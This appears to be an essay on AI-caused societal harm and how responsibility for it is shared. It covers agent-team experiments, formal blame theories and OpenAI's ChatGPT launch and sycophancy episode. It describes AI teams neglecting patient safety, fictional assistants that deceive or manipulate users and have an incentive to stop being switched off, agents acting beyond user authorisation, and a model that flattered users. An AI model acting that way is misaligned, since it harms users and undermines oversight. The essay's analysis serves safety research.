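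No AI system or person needs to plan any of this. People could lose most of their influence while the economy grows and they remain comfortable, so there may be no obvious disaster to investigate. Still, Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI companies already have an incentive to resist some forms of regulation to protect future profits. A company that lobbies against safeguards contributes more than a shop that buys a stock-management program. And now that researchers have described the danger in public, the largest contributors can less easily say they had no reason to expect it. The tree doesn't reflect these differences, because the branch that classifies the case as Type 1 comes before the question of what anyone expected.

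Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts of this kind leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the danger worse. The society they describe slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", whereas Jedlička says a real one would contain movements, countermovements and serious conflict. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

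People's expectations can also change what happens. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to displace people could provoke a political reaction long before AI displaces them. Jedlička thinks this reaction could itself cause some of the most serious disruption.

The objection is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and spend several pages on possible countermeasures. But they mostly explain why resistance might fail, and say little about how often it succeeds. Jedlička is right that this affects how likely the outcome is. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimated a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that humanity gradually hands control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. That seems too confident for an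 argument that relies so heavily on people failing to agree.

### An experiment with teams of AI agents

Researchers can test whether AI agents neglect a shared danger when they work in groups, though not at the scale of a whole economy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model, for five Anthropic models.

Critch and Russell took the idea of diffused responsibility partly from social psychology. In well-known experiments published in 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were less likely to help in an apparent emergency if they believed others were also aware of it. In this research, the term concerns whether someone who would act when alone fails to act in a group, whereas Critch and Russell use it for how an investigator should divide the blame afterwards. Some formal theorems also address how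 to divide blame.

The main comparison was between one agent that wrote a whole program alone and a team in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. The coders shared files but couldn't message one another. The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had records of 400 patients, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested the finished program on another 100, of whom 28 had sepsis.

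The agents could not meet both of their goals, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The safety score was the share of cases caught. Catching 95% would require treating at least 27 patients, and even if the program treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445. To stay within budget, the program could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases.

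A second task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles. The safety goal was to keep misinformation to at most 5% of the list, and the business goal was to reach five million views. The business goal was impossible, because the 50 most-viewed articles had only about 4.3 million views in total. Of those articles, 72% were misinformation, so aiming for views also made the list less safe. Here the safety score was the share of the list that wasn't misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the average safety score was for teams than for single agents. A typical combination of model and set-up had about 30 runs.

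| Model | Fall on the sepsis task | Fall on the news task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest drop on one task and the smallest on the other. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of its copies will behave, and a team that does well on one task may not do well on another.

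### Why the teams did worse

To find out whether diffusion explained the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts of every run. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix the problem. It also recorded whether agents said somebody else should fix it or argued that it didn't need fixing. The model had to support each positive finding with a quotation.

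Mythos Preview teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did and were less likely to notice the harm. When they did notice it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Agents tended to stay within the task the manager had given them. Users often want this from an agent, but it meant that the combined program could have dangers that no agent was responsible for addressing.

In 1,054 runs of the sepsis task, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on average across the models. Controlling for whether anyone had tested the program reduced the gap to 18.4 points. The gap fell to 16.8 after also controlling for whether anyone had noticed harm, and to 3.9 after adding whether anyone had tried to fix the harm. Together, these three behaviours accounted for about 84% of the gap.

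That figure doesn't prove that diffusion caused 84% of the harm. Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned the team structures, so the structures did cause the overall differences in safety, but the researchers only observed whether agents tested and fixed their work. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements despite instructions to avoid hindsight.

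On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and the result was not statistically significant. Agents in teams noticed misinformation in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% for harm on the sepsis task. Diffusion explains the sepsis result well but leaves most of the news result unexplained.

The experiment also tested remedies. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better, but not for every model.

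The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, it brought teams back to the single-agent level. For Mythos Preview, it raised the score by 84 points over the ordinary team, which more than closed the gap. It also worked best overall on the news task, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. The document didn't make agents test the whole program more often, so it seems to have helped by making them more cautious in their own parts of the work.

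Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with predatory lending or evading sanctions. They compared teams of eleven or twelve agents with a single agent, using an AI judge to score the proposals for ethics. Teams scored clearly lower with Opus 4.1 and somewhat lower with Opus 4.7, and the gaps were smaller for the other models. For Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised its score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. The comparison excludes runs that produced no proposal. For one model, this removed 124 of the 150 single-agent runs with prompts that emphasised business goals. If some of those agents were refusing to help, the scores leave out their most ethical behaviour.

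### From a software team to a society

The experiment shows that a group can produce a dangerous result even when its members all use the same model and have no conflicting goals. It also suggests that general appeals to act responsibly have little effect unless someone has both the job of checking the whole system and the power to change it. Trading firms in the flash crash were in a similar position to the coders, since each could control its own program but not the market.

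But a software team is a poor model of a society in several ways. The agents had one manager and no rivals, while companies compete and may gain by ignoring a danger. The researchers could appoint a safety lead by changing a prompt, but no one holds an equivalent role over every company and government, and people would disagree about who should. On the other hand, societies have courts, newspapers, elections and protest movements, which the agents lacked. Sonnet 4.6 also showed almost no gap on the sepsis task, so working in a group does not always lead to neglect.

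A disaster caused by the team's failures wouldn't count as Type 1. If a company used such a team to build a sepsis program for hospitals, the company would be a unified group, primarily accountable for what it built. The experiment is therefore evidence about how responsibility can get lost inside an organisation, but only indirect evidence about harms for which no organisation is primarily accountable.

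### Regulation, oversight and a new discipline

Lawsuits alone are unlikely to prevent Type 1 harms, because such diffuse harm is hard to trace to a particular defendant. Critch and Russell propose three remedies that build on one another.

Critch and Russell argue for regulating algorithms by comparing them with food. A little lead in each meal can slowly damage people's mental health, although nobody can notice it in any one meal. Regulators prevent this by testing products and requiring shops and pharmacies to keep clear records. Critch and Russell propose similar classification and testing for algorithms, and suggest that companies could report their use of computing power as they report their use of money. They warn that rules in only a few places may move harmful algorithms elsewhere without stopping them.

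Testing products one at a time would catch some dangers, but perhaps not the one in the flash crash, since the fund's selling program might have passed a test in a calm market. Critch and Russell therefore also want worldwide oversight. The overseeing institutions would have to judge whether humanity can still shut down or redirect the "algorithmic economy", and look for production webs before they become self-sufficient. Critch and Russell leave open whether the information should go to governments, an international body, a professional organisation or the whole public.

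After the flash crash, US regulators introduced a simple form of such oversight. MarketWatch reported that a new pilot rule paused trading for five minutes in any covered share whose price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes. The rule works without anyone understanding each firm's program or deciding whom to blame, but it relies on a public price and a rough idea of how fast that price normally moves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for gradual disempowerment, such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. It is much harder to say what level of these indicators should trigger a pause, or what should be paused.

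The new discipline is meant to answer such questions. Critch and Russell expect it to combine control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory, and they suggest starting with simplified mathematical models and diagrams of how algorithms and people affect one another. Researchers would also have to make value judgements, because a model of the economy can show that human influence is shrinking but not how much of it people should be willing to give up for cheaper goods.

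An overseer with enough knowledge and power to intervene would fill part of the safety lead's role in the experiment. If it ignored a warning, people would at least know whom to question. But Kulveit and colleagues' concern about shifting the problem applies here, since an institution powerful enough to stop the world's automated companies would itself need someone to hold it accountable.

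## Can shared responsibility be measured or designed away?

An institution that oversees the world's algorithms may itself need an overseer, so it would help to know whether decisions can be divided up so that exactly one party is answerable for each outcome. A few logicians and computer scientists have studied this question mathematically. They define responsibility precisely enough to calculate it, then work out which decision procedures make one party, several parties or nobody responsible.

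### The power to prevent an outcome

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, start from the principle, formulated by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in 1969, that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Under their strict interpretation, an agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did.

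The main example treats the US Congress as a single agent. Congress passes a bill to fund AI research, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. If the president signs the bill, only Congress is responsible for the new law. Congress could have rejected the bill, but the president had no sure way to stop it, because Congress might have overridden a veto.

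The veto is thus a case of diffusion, in the sense that several agents are responsible, rather than a responsibility gap. Type 1 of the six-type tree can include both, since either may leave no group primarily accountable.

### Elected dictatorships

In this work, a "dictator" is an agent that can force any possible outcome no matter what the others do. Congress is a dictator from the start because it can kill a bill by rejecting it, or make it law by passing it and overriding any veto.

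A procedure is an "elected dictatorship" if every route through it reaches a point where one agent can decide the outcome alone. The term applies even if there is no election. Naumov and Tao imagine a colony whose assembly can send a bill to either the governor or the king. The governor can return the bill to the assembly for a final vote or pass it on to the king, whose decision is final. Nobody controls the result at the outset, but the bill always ends up with either the assembly or the king, who can then accept or reject it alone.

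Naumov and Tao prove that if agents act in turn and know all the earlier choices, any procedure that never produces diffusion of responsibility must be an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one must be a dictator from the start. The procedure can be treated as a race to become dictator, and in a two-player game of this kind, one player always has a winning strategy. That player can secure control and then choose the outcome, so they had full control from the beginning.

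Concentrating power is necessary to avoid diffusing responsibility in these procedures, but it isn't sufficient. Congress, for example, is a dictator, yet it shares responsibility with the president when a vetoed bill fails.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that a yes-or-no procedure has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. An elected dictatorship has no gap because the dictator could have forced the opposite result, so at least one agent is responsible whatever happens. For example, suppose a university dean can either settle a question alone or give it to a committee of three, who vote by paper ballot. No committee member can guarantee a majority, so none of them is responsible for the result. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have settled the question either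 way.

The theorem about diffusion doesn't apply to simultaneous votes. When three people mark their ballots at the same time, none of them can guarantee the result, so none of them is responsible for it. The ballot therefore avoids diffusion without a dictator, but it leaves a gap in responsibility. The theorem about gaps implies this, since it does cover simultaneous votes.

Secrecy about earlier moves causes a different problem. Suppose Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob draws the short one and loses. Bob had a winning move but couldn't know which it was, so it would be odd to hold him responsible for losing. Naumov and Tao therefore require agents to know that their strategy would work. With this change, the procedures without gaps no longer correspond exactly to elected dictatorships, but lie somewhere between a narrower and a broader version of them.

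### Degrees of responsibility

Naumov and Tao's definition does not allow for degrees of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's choice decisive. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before a given voter's choice is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so each of those voters has degree 1. The five losing voters did not help cause the victory, so their degree is 0.

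The two approaches treat other people's choices differently. Naumov and Tao ask what an agent could have guaranteed no matter what everyone after it did. Chockler and Halpern start from what the others actually did and count how many of those choices would have to change.

Chockler and Halpern's measure matches ordinary judgements fairly well. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado found in experiments that the measure predicted how people assign responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual model did.

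But Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". The only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have degree 1, although the second could fairly say that 99 others voted the same way. The measure also doesn't account for what people knew, so they define a "degree of blame", which averages an agent's degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be the live one, each has degree of blame 1/10. A court could instead base blame on what someone should have known, such as drug side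 effects that a doctor failed to look up.

Chockler and Halpern's degrees don't add up to a fixed total, which makes them awkward for dividing costs. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 12%, so the avoidable part is 88 percentage points. The chance would have been 20% if only the first car had braked and 60% if only the second had.

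The first car's failure to brake adds 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 if the second car brakes, and 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 if it doesn't. Its share is the average, 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car a share of 0.24, for a total of 0.88. The first car gets the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work.

### Five laboratories

Suppose five laboratories decide in turn whether to release a powerful AI model, each knowing what the earlier ones did. One or two releases are harmless, but three or more cause societal-scale harm.

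First, suppose all five release. When the third laboratory decides, two models are already out. If it holds back, the fourth or fifth could still make the third release. The first two laboratories have even less control, and the last two act when the harm is already certain. No laboratory could have guaranteed safety, so none is responsible under Naumov and Tao's definition. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, each laboratory has a degree of responsibility of 1/(2+1) = 1/3, because two others would have to hold back before its release became decisive.

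Now suppose only the first, second and fifth laboratories release their models. The fifth sees two models already out and could prevent the harm by holding back, so it alone is responsible on Naumov and Tao's definition. But the harm would not have happened if any one of the three had held back, so all three have degree 1.

The table adds two more cases. The last column applies Mu and Najib's method, treating each laboratory's choice as fixed in advance.

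| Laboratories that release | Responsible under Naumov and Tao's definition | Chockler and Halpern's degree for each releaser | Mu and Najib's share for each releaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | None | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| First, second, fifth | Fifth | 1 | 1/3 |
| First, second, fourth | None | 1 | 1/3 |
| Third, fourth, fifth | Third, fourth and fifth | 1 | 1/3 |

The laboratories' choices can combine in 32 ways, and 16 of them cause the harm. In ten of those 16, at least three of the first four laboratories release, and nobody is responsible by Naumov and Tao's definition. In the other six, the fifth laboratory is responsible, alone in three cases and with others in three. A simple rule about five laboratories therefore produces both gaps and diffusion, as the theorems imply for a procedure that isn't an elected dictatorship.

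The third row of the table is the hardest to accept. The fifth laboratory held back, so the harm would not have happened if the fourth had held back too. Yet the fourth is not responsible under Naumov and Tao's definition, because the fifth might have released. Thompson rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing, and the fourth laboratory can say only that someone else could have. The definition therefore works better as a measure of control than of blame.

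Chockler and Halpern's degrees seem closer to the truth in that case, but in the second row they don't reflect a difference between the first laboratory and the fifth. The fifth knew its release would cause the harm, whereas the first had to guess what the others would do. The degree of blame accounts for this. If the first laboratory thought each of the other four had a 50% chance of releasing, its degree of blame is (6/16 × 1) + (4/16 × 1/2) + (1/16 × 1/3), or about 0.52, while the fifth's is 1.

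All these calculations assume a complete record of who did what and in what order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when many AI agents act together, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions, and that some outcomes have no single point of failure.

### Naming a party without giving it control

One response to a responsibility gap is to name someone who must answer for the harm. If a treaty named the first of the five laboratories, victims would have someone to pursue, but no one would be better able to prevent the harm. That laboratory could hold back and still be punished for what the others did.

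*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) applies Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to human operators who bear liability for failures they couldn't prevent. A similar problem can arise in a team of AI agents, where the coordinating agent has formal authority but sees little of the others' reasoning, and the agents doing the work lack the wider context.

*Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) considers the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The system was designed to hand control to the human driver a few seconds before a collision. In Naumov's simplified model, both the autopilot and the driver could have prevented the death, so both are responsible. Naumov suggests letting only the driver decide when to take over, which would make the driver solely responsible for a collision that followed. That would settle whom to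 blame, but it might not make the road safer, because a driver who could prevent a collision in the model may be unable to recognise the danger in time.

Naumov also suggests hiding information. For example, three cars at an intersection might collide only if all three choose the same action. If they choose in turn and see one another's choices, the second and third could each prevent a crash by choosing differently from the first. Hiding the first car's choice from the second leaves only the third responsible, but the second car can then no longer avoid the crash deliberately. The equivalent for AI laboratories would be to keep them ignorant of each other's plans, which conflicts with the worldwide oversight that Critch and Russell want.

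### The power to stop

A single accountable party needs enough power to prevent the harm, but not necessarily a dictator's power. Naumov and Tao's theorems cover responsibility for every outcome, good or bad. If only harm needs a responsible party, a veto is enough. US missile launches work roughly this way: the president must authorise a launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. Any of the three can prevent a launch, so all three are responsible if one happens, although none can launch the missiles alone.

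In the laboratory example, a regulator that could block every release after the second would always be responsible if harm followed. It couldn't force anyone to release a model, so it wouldn't be a dictator. This seems the most promising way to close the gap. The safety lead that helped some AI teams had a similar advantage because it could change the whole program.

The regulator would still hold considerable power. It could keep later companies out of the market, so the first two to release would have a strong reason to influence it. It might also block a useful model that would have done no harm. A veto can leave nobody responsible when something good fails to happen. In the missile example, if the country is under nuclear attack and the president doesn't order a counterstrike, nobody is responsible for the lack of one, because the president couldn't have guaranteed that both officers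 would turn their keys.

The result therefore depends heavily on what happens by default. Jiang and Naumov discuss US states where a prisoner on death row is spared only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board refuses first and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible for the execution, because the board couldn't guarantee the governor's support and the governor couldn't overrule the board. Having the governor decide first doesn't solve the problem. By the same reasoning, if AI development continues unless every government agrees to stop it, a disaster may leave no government responsible, but if development needs every government's permission, all of them are responsible.

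People would also want a check on the regulator, such as a parliament that can overrule it and block a release. But then both are responsible when they let a harmful model through, much as Congress and the president are both responsible for the failed bill. Naumov and Tao's result for two agents shows that whenever two bodies act in turn with full information and neither has complete control, some outcome will leave both responsible.

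A society that wants protection from disaster should probably accept some diffusion of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern point out that in a fault-tolerant system, no component should have a high degree of responsibility for the outcome. If safety depends on one regulator, a single mistake or bribe can defeat it. If two independent bodies can each block a release, both must fail before harm occurs, although each may then blame the other.

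Complicated rules are hard to check for these problems. With 40 companies each making one yes-or-no choice, there are about a trillion combinations. Jiang and Naumov studied rules written as logical formulas, for agents that each act once in a fixed order. Their results imply that if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no efficient method can check every such rule for gaps or diffusion. Simple rules, like the one for the five laboratories, are easy to check.

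### Responsibility for the gap

When nobody is responsible for an outcome, Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, suggest looking for whoever could have prevented that gap. If a conference reviewer neglects a paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody was assigned to review it, the person who should have assigned a reviewer has "second-order" responsibility, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. There can be a gap at this level too, which leads to third-order responsibility, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents each act once, in turn, someone is always responsible at level n or lower.

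When all five laboratories release, nobody has first-order or second-order responsibility. The first, second and third laboratories each have third-order responsibility, because any of them could have ensured, by holding back, that someone had first-order or second-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov present higher-order responsibility as a way to avoid diffusing responsibility across a group, but here three laboratories still share it. It is also hard to imagine a court penalising a laboratory for failing to ensure that someone had lower-order responsibility.

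Second-order responsibility is much easier to use. A government that chose not to give a regulator the power to block the third release is in much the same position as the conference organiser who never assigned a reviewer.

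## What if the creators misjudge how large or how harmful the effects will be?

When a single group clearly built the technology, it is easier to say whose conduct to examine, and the harder question is what that group expected. In Type 2 of the six-type tree, the creators expected no major impact on society, while in Type 3 they expected a major impact and thought it would be good.

### Bigger than expected

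Critch and Russell illustrate Type 2 with two fictional stories. In one, the Hate Speech Leak, a social media company wants a tool that flags hate speech, so its researchers train a text generator to write large amounts of it for testing. The generator's inventive examples help the company build a robust detector. Then the examples leak onto the internet, where people who want to stir up hatred reuse them as "scientifically proven insults".

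In the Indulging Advice Bot scenario, a chatbot helps people talk about stress. Users in a six-month test report large benefits and almost no regrets, so the makers release a free version that works offline. Soon more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. The bot often advises them to distance themselves from whatever is causing their stress. One person alone would usually think only briefly about quitting a job or dropping out of college. But when several friends get the same advice, each finds the others considering the same step, and it starts to feel acceptable. Whole groups quit or drop out together, education suffers and unemployment rises.

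The company in the first story knew how inventive the insults were. It expected no major impact only because it assumed the insults would stay inside the building, so its mistake was mostly about security. The makers of the advice bot tested it and then released it on purpose, but their test missed the problem because they recruited individuals rather than groups of friends.

A larger test of the same kind might have missed it too. Suppose everyone has four close friends and users are spread randomly among young adults. If one young adult in a thousand uses the bot, a user has about a 0.4% chance of having a close friend who also uses it. Once half of young adults use it, the chance is about 94%.

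### One copy and a million copies

Critch and Russell use the term "scope sensitivity" for the idea that an AI system should behave differently, and usually more cautiously, when many copies of it are running. A bot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park gives that person a pleasant walk, but if a million copies each persuade someone to go at the same time, the park is overcrowded. To avoid this, each copy needs to know roughly how many others there are, which requires some communication between copies, perhaps through people who limit the size of a trial.

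The advice bot's makers gave up this possibility when they released a version that runs offline, because its copies can't count one another. Counting could have helped in the park, where the effects add up, because a bot with that count could recommend somewhere else. It might not have been enough among friends, where the advice itself has a stronger effect on each person. To allow for that, the copies would need data on who is friends with whom, which raises privacy problems.

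Critch and Russell also suggest barring a system from influencing some features of society, such as the employment rate. The system could predict the effects of its actions and avoid those that affect a protected feature. Alternatively, a trusted outside source could measure the impact and send the system a signal, which the system would learn to keep low without understanding the reasons. Similarly, people often comply when a neighbour tells them to mind their own business, even if they don't know why.

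Either method needs a definition of impact. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that researchers typically choose a baseline, often what would have happened if the system had done nothing, and penalise departures from it. Roughly, the system maximises its reward for the task minus a penalty for the changes it causes. One measure, relative reachability, penalises a system for making some states of the world impossible to reach. Another, attainable utility, protects the ability to achieve goals other than the one the system was given. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that such measures depend on observing the state of the world, which is hard for advanced agents in open-ended settings.

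A limit on each copy can also fail when there are many copies. Suppose each copy of an advice bot is allowed to raise a user's chance of quitting their job by at most one in a thousand. Ten million copies with one user each could all stay within the limit and still cause 10,000 resignations. The permitted impact per copy would have to shrink as the number of copies grew.

When Critch and Russell wrote in 2023, researchers had barely tried impact limits in real-world settings and had not applied them to language systems. Since then, researchers have begun measuring the side effects of language-model agents, often by checking whether the user authorised a change rather than how far the world has moved from a baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines "collateral damage" as changes an agent makes outside the user's authorisation. For example, an agent unsure which email the user means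 may guess and send a message anyway. In tests of 11 leading models on 201 tasks, 15.2% of all runs caused collateral damage, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which covers coding agents, calls this combination of success and damage "harmful success" and warns that users may not notice the damage because the task appears to have gone well.

Remedies are at an earlier stage. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists controlling side effects as one way to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes. Some researchers label software tools so that agents know what the tools can do. But *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found that none of its trained agents learned to ask which contact the user meant when this was unclear.

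This work addresses a narrower problem than the one in the stories. The advice bot would probably pass these tests, since it deletes no files, sends no messages and gives users the advice they asked for.

### Worse than expected

In Critch and Russell's stories about Type 3, the creators know they are building something important but measure the wrong thing. A technology company with over a billion users releases the Cynical Email Helper, which drafts replies and privately explains to the user why each one is a good idea. When Julia invites the user to a party, the helper suggests asking to arrive late and says there is no need to mention the earlier plans with Kevin, because Julia might be jealous or offended.

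The helper learns from whether users send its drafts. Users send more drafts when an explanation makes them nervous, because the helper then seems to be guiding them through a tricky situation. Over several years, people become more secretive, distrustful and easily offended. The creators wish they had also asked users how they felt about their email.

The Corrupt Mediator does similar damage to institutions. Governments use it to negotiate laws and treaties, and its makers train it to increase engagement. It keeps settling short-term disputes, which pleases officials, but it also makes the agreements between their governments ever more complex. The governments come to depend on it to manage foreign affairs. Trade declines, and wars become more frequent.

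This behaviour can emerge without anyone designing it. Suppose users send 60% of drafts that come with a reassuring explanation and 70% of those that come with a worrying one. If training rewards the system for each draft sent, it will drift towards worrying explanations, even though an engineer reading any one of them might see nothing wrong.

Critch and Russell describe several ways this kind of training can go wrong. If a system learns only from users' approval, it can succeed by deceiving them into thinking it is more helpful than it is. If it learns from engagement, it can succeed by creating problems that make users need it more, which Critch and Russell call "racketeering". The email helper does this by making people anxious about their friends, and the mediator by making treaties too complicated to manage without it. A user who switches the system off provides no more approval or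 engagement, so the system also has an incentive to prevent that by deceiving users or making them dependent.

### Assistance games

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, now usually called an assistance game. It is a mathematical game between a person and an AI system. The system's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are and has to learn about them from the person's behaviour.

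The uncertainty gives the system a reason to let the person stop it. Suppose an assistant thinks an action has a 70% chance of benefiting the user by 10 points and a 30% chance of harming them by 10. If it acts regardless, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it lets the user switch it off first, and the user does so exactly when the action would be harmful, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 10 = 7. So the assistant does better by its own standard if it doesn't disable the switch. If it were certain that the action was good, keeping the switch would not raise the expected benefit.

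Deceiving the user is also a poor strategy in this game, because it spoils the system's evidence about what the user wants. Creating problems for the user doesn't help either, since the system gains nothing from engagement itself.

But the method can fail if the designers get the details of the game wrong. An email helper that treats every click as a considered choice may conclude that a nervous user wanted the guarded reply. It could then be mistaken and also lose the uncertainty that made it cautious.

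A deeper difficulty is that the technology may change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Someone who has grown distrustful after years of using the helper may sincerely want guarded emails. Critch and Russell say some users might endorse AI changing their core values, while others might find the idea horrific. The simplest assistance games don't address this, which seems a serious gap for systems that mainly tell people things.

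*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses a similar remedy. Its theory concerns systems whose designers fix the objective before the system learns about its environment. It suggests that a system should do better if it keeps updating its objective through feedback, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of, or by learning from its surroundings. Designers can instead limit what the system can do, but that also limits how useful it can be.

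### From one user to a society

An assistance game with one person and one system covers what Critch and Russell call "single/single delegation". That would not be enough in the Corrupt Mediator, because an official might want a dispute settled by Friday, and a system that fulfilled this wish perfectly could still leave the official's country worse off.

Critch and Russell therefore turn to "multi/single delegation", where several people depend on one system. Even an ordinary product involves at least four players: the system, its creators, its users, and the rest of society. The creators and users each want particular benefits, and people who never use the product, such as Julia in the email helper example, may bear some of the harm.

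In "multi/multi delegation", many people rely on many AI systems, and those systems may work against each other. If two companies each have an AI negotiator that serves only its own side, both may end up with a worse deal than if the negotiators had cooperated. Critch and Russell say that researchers will need a mathematical framework for such cases, but they don't provide one. The framework would need a rule for how much weight to give each person's preferences, and mathematics alone can't determine that rule.

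### The launch of ChatGPT

Two episodes at OpenAI give a rough test of these types. Neither was clearly a societal-scale harm, but the evidence of what the company expected is unusually good.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview to gather feedback and learn about the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), most guesses in an internal poll were between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and staff dismissed a suggestion of a million as wildly optimistic. Willison (2023) quotes a report of a staff betting pool in which the highest guess for the first week was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days, so most of the staff who guessed were too low by a factor of ten or more.

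Their low guesses were reasonable. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft event earlier that year and attracted almost no interest. It had also given the prototype to about 50 friends and family members, and only about a tenth of them used it every day. The one hint of the demand to come was that two of the testers used it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

The team expected little new danger either. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that the team "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk", because the underlying model was already available to developers. After the launch, problems the team already knew about, such as bias, became critical because so many people were using the chatbot. This is good evidence for scope sensitivity, since the flaws were mostly old and the main change was the number of users.

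Whether OpenAI "expected a major impact" depends on what counts as the technology. In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that the company always knew "abstractly" that AI would reach a tipping point, but was surprised that ChatGPT turned out to be it. OpenAI therefore expected a major impact from its research as a whole, but not from the chatbot. Judging the chatbot seems better, because the company was deciding whether to release it. But if investigators always judge only the latest product, a company with enormous ambitions can claim at every step that it expected little to happen.

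### An update that flattered users

In April 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model for most users. The company could hardly have been surprised by how many people the update reached. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

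The cause resembled the one in the Cynical Email Helper. OpenAI had made several changes, including adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that people who tried a new version of ChatGPT preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released this version even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to please and had set up an internal channel to discuss the problem.

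An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks returning users because their return shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is partly true, since people tend to abandon useless products, but they also return to products they depend on. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so the result doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, but it does show that heavy use is weak evidence of benefit.

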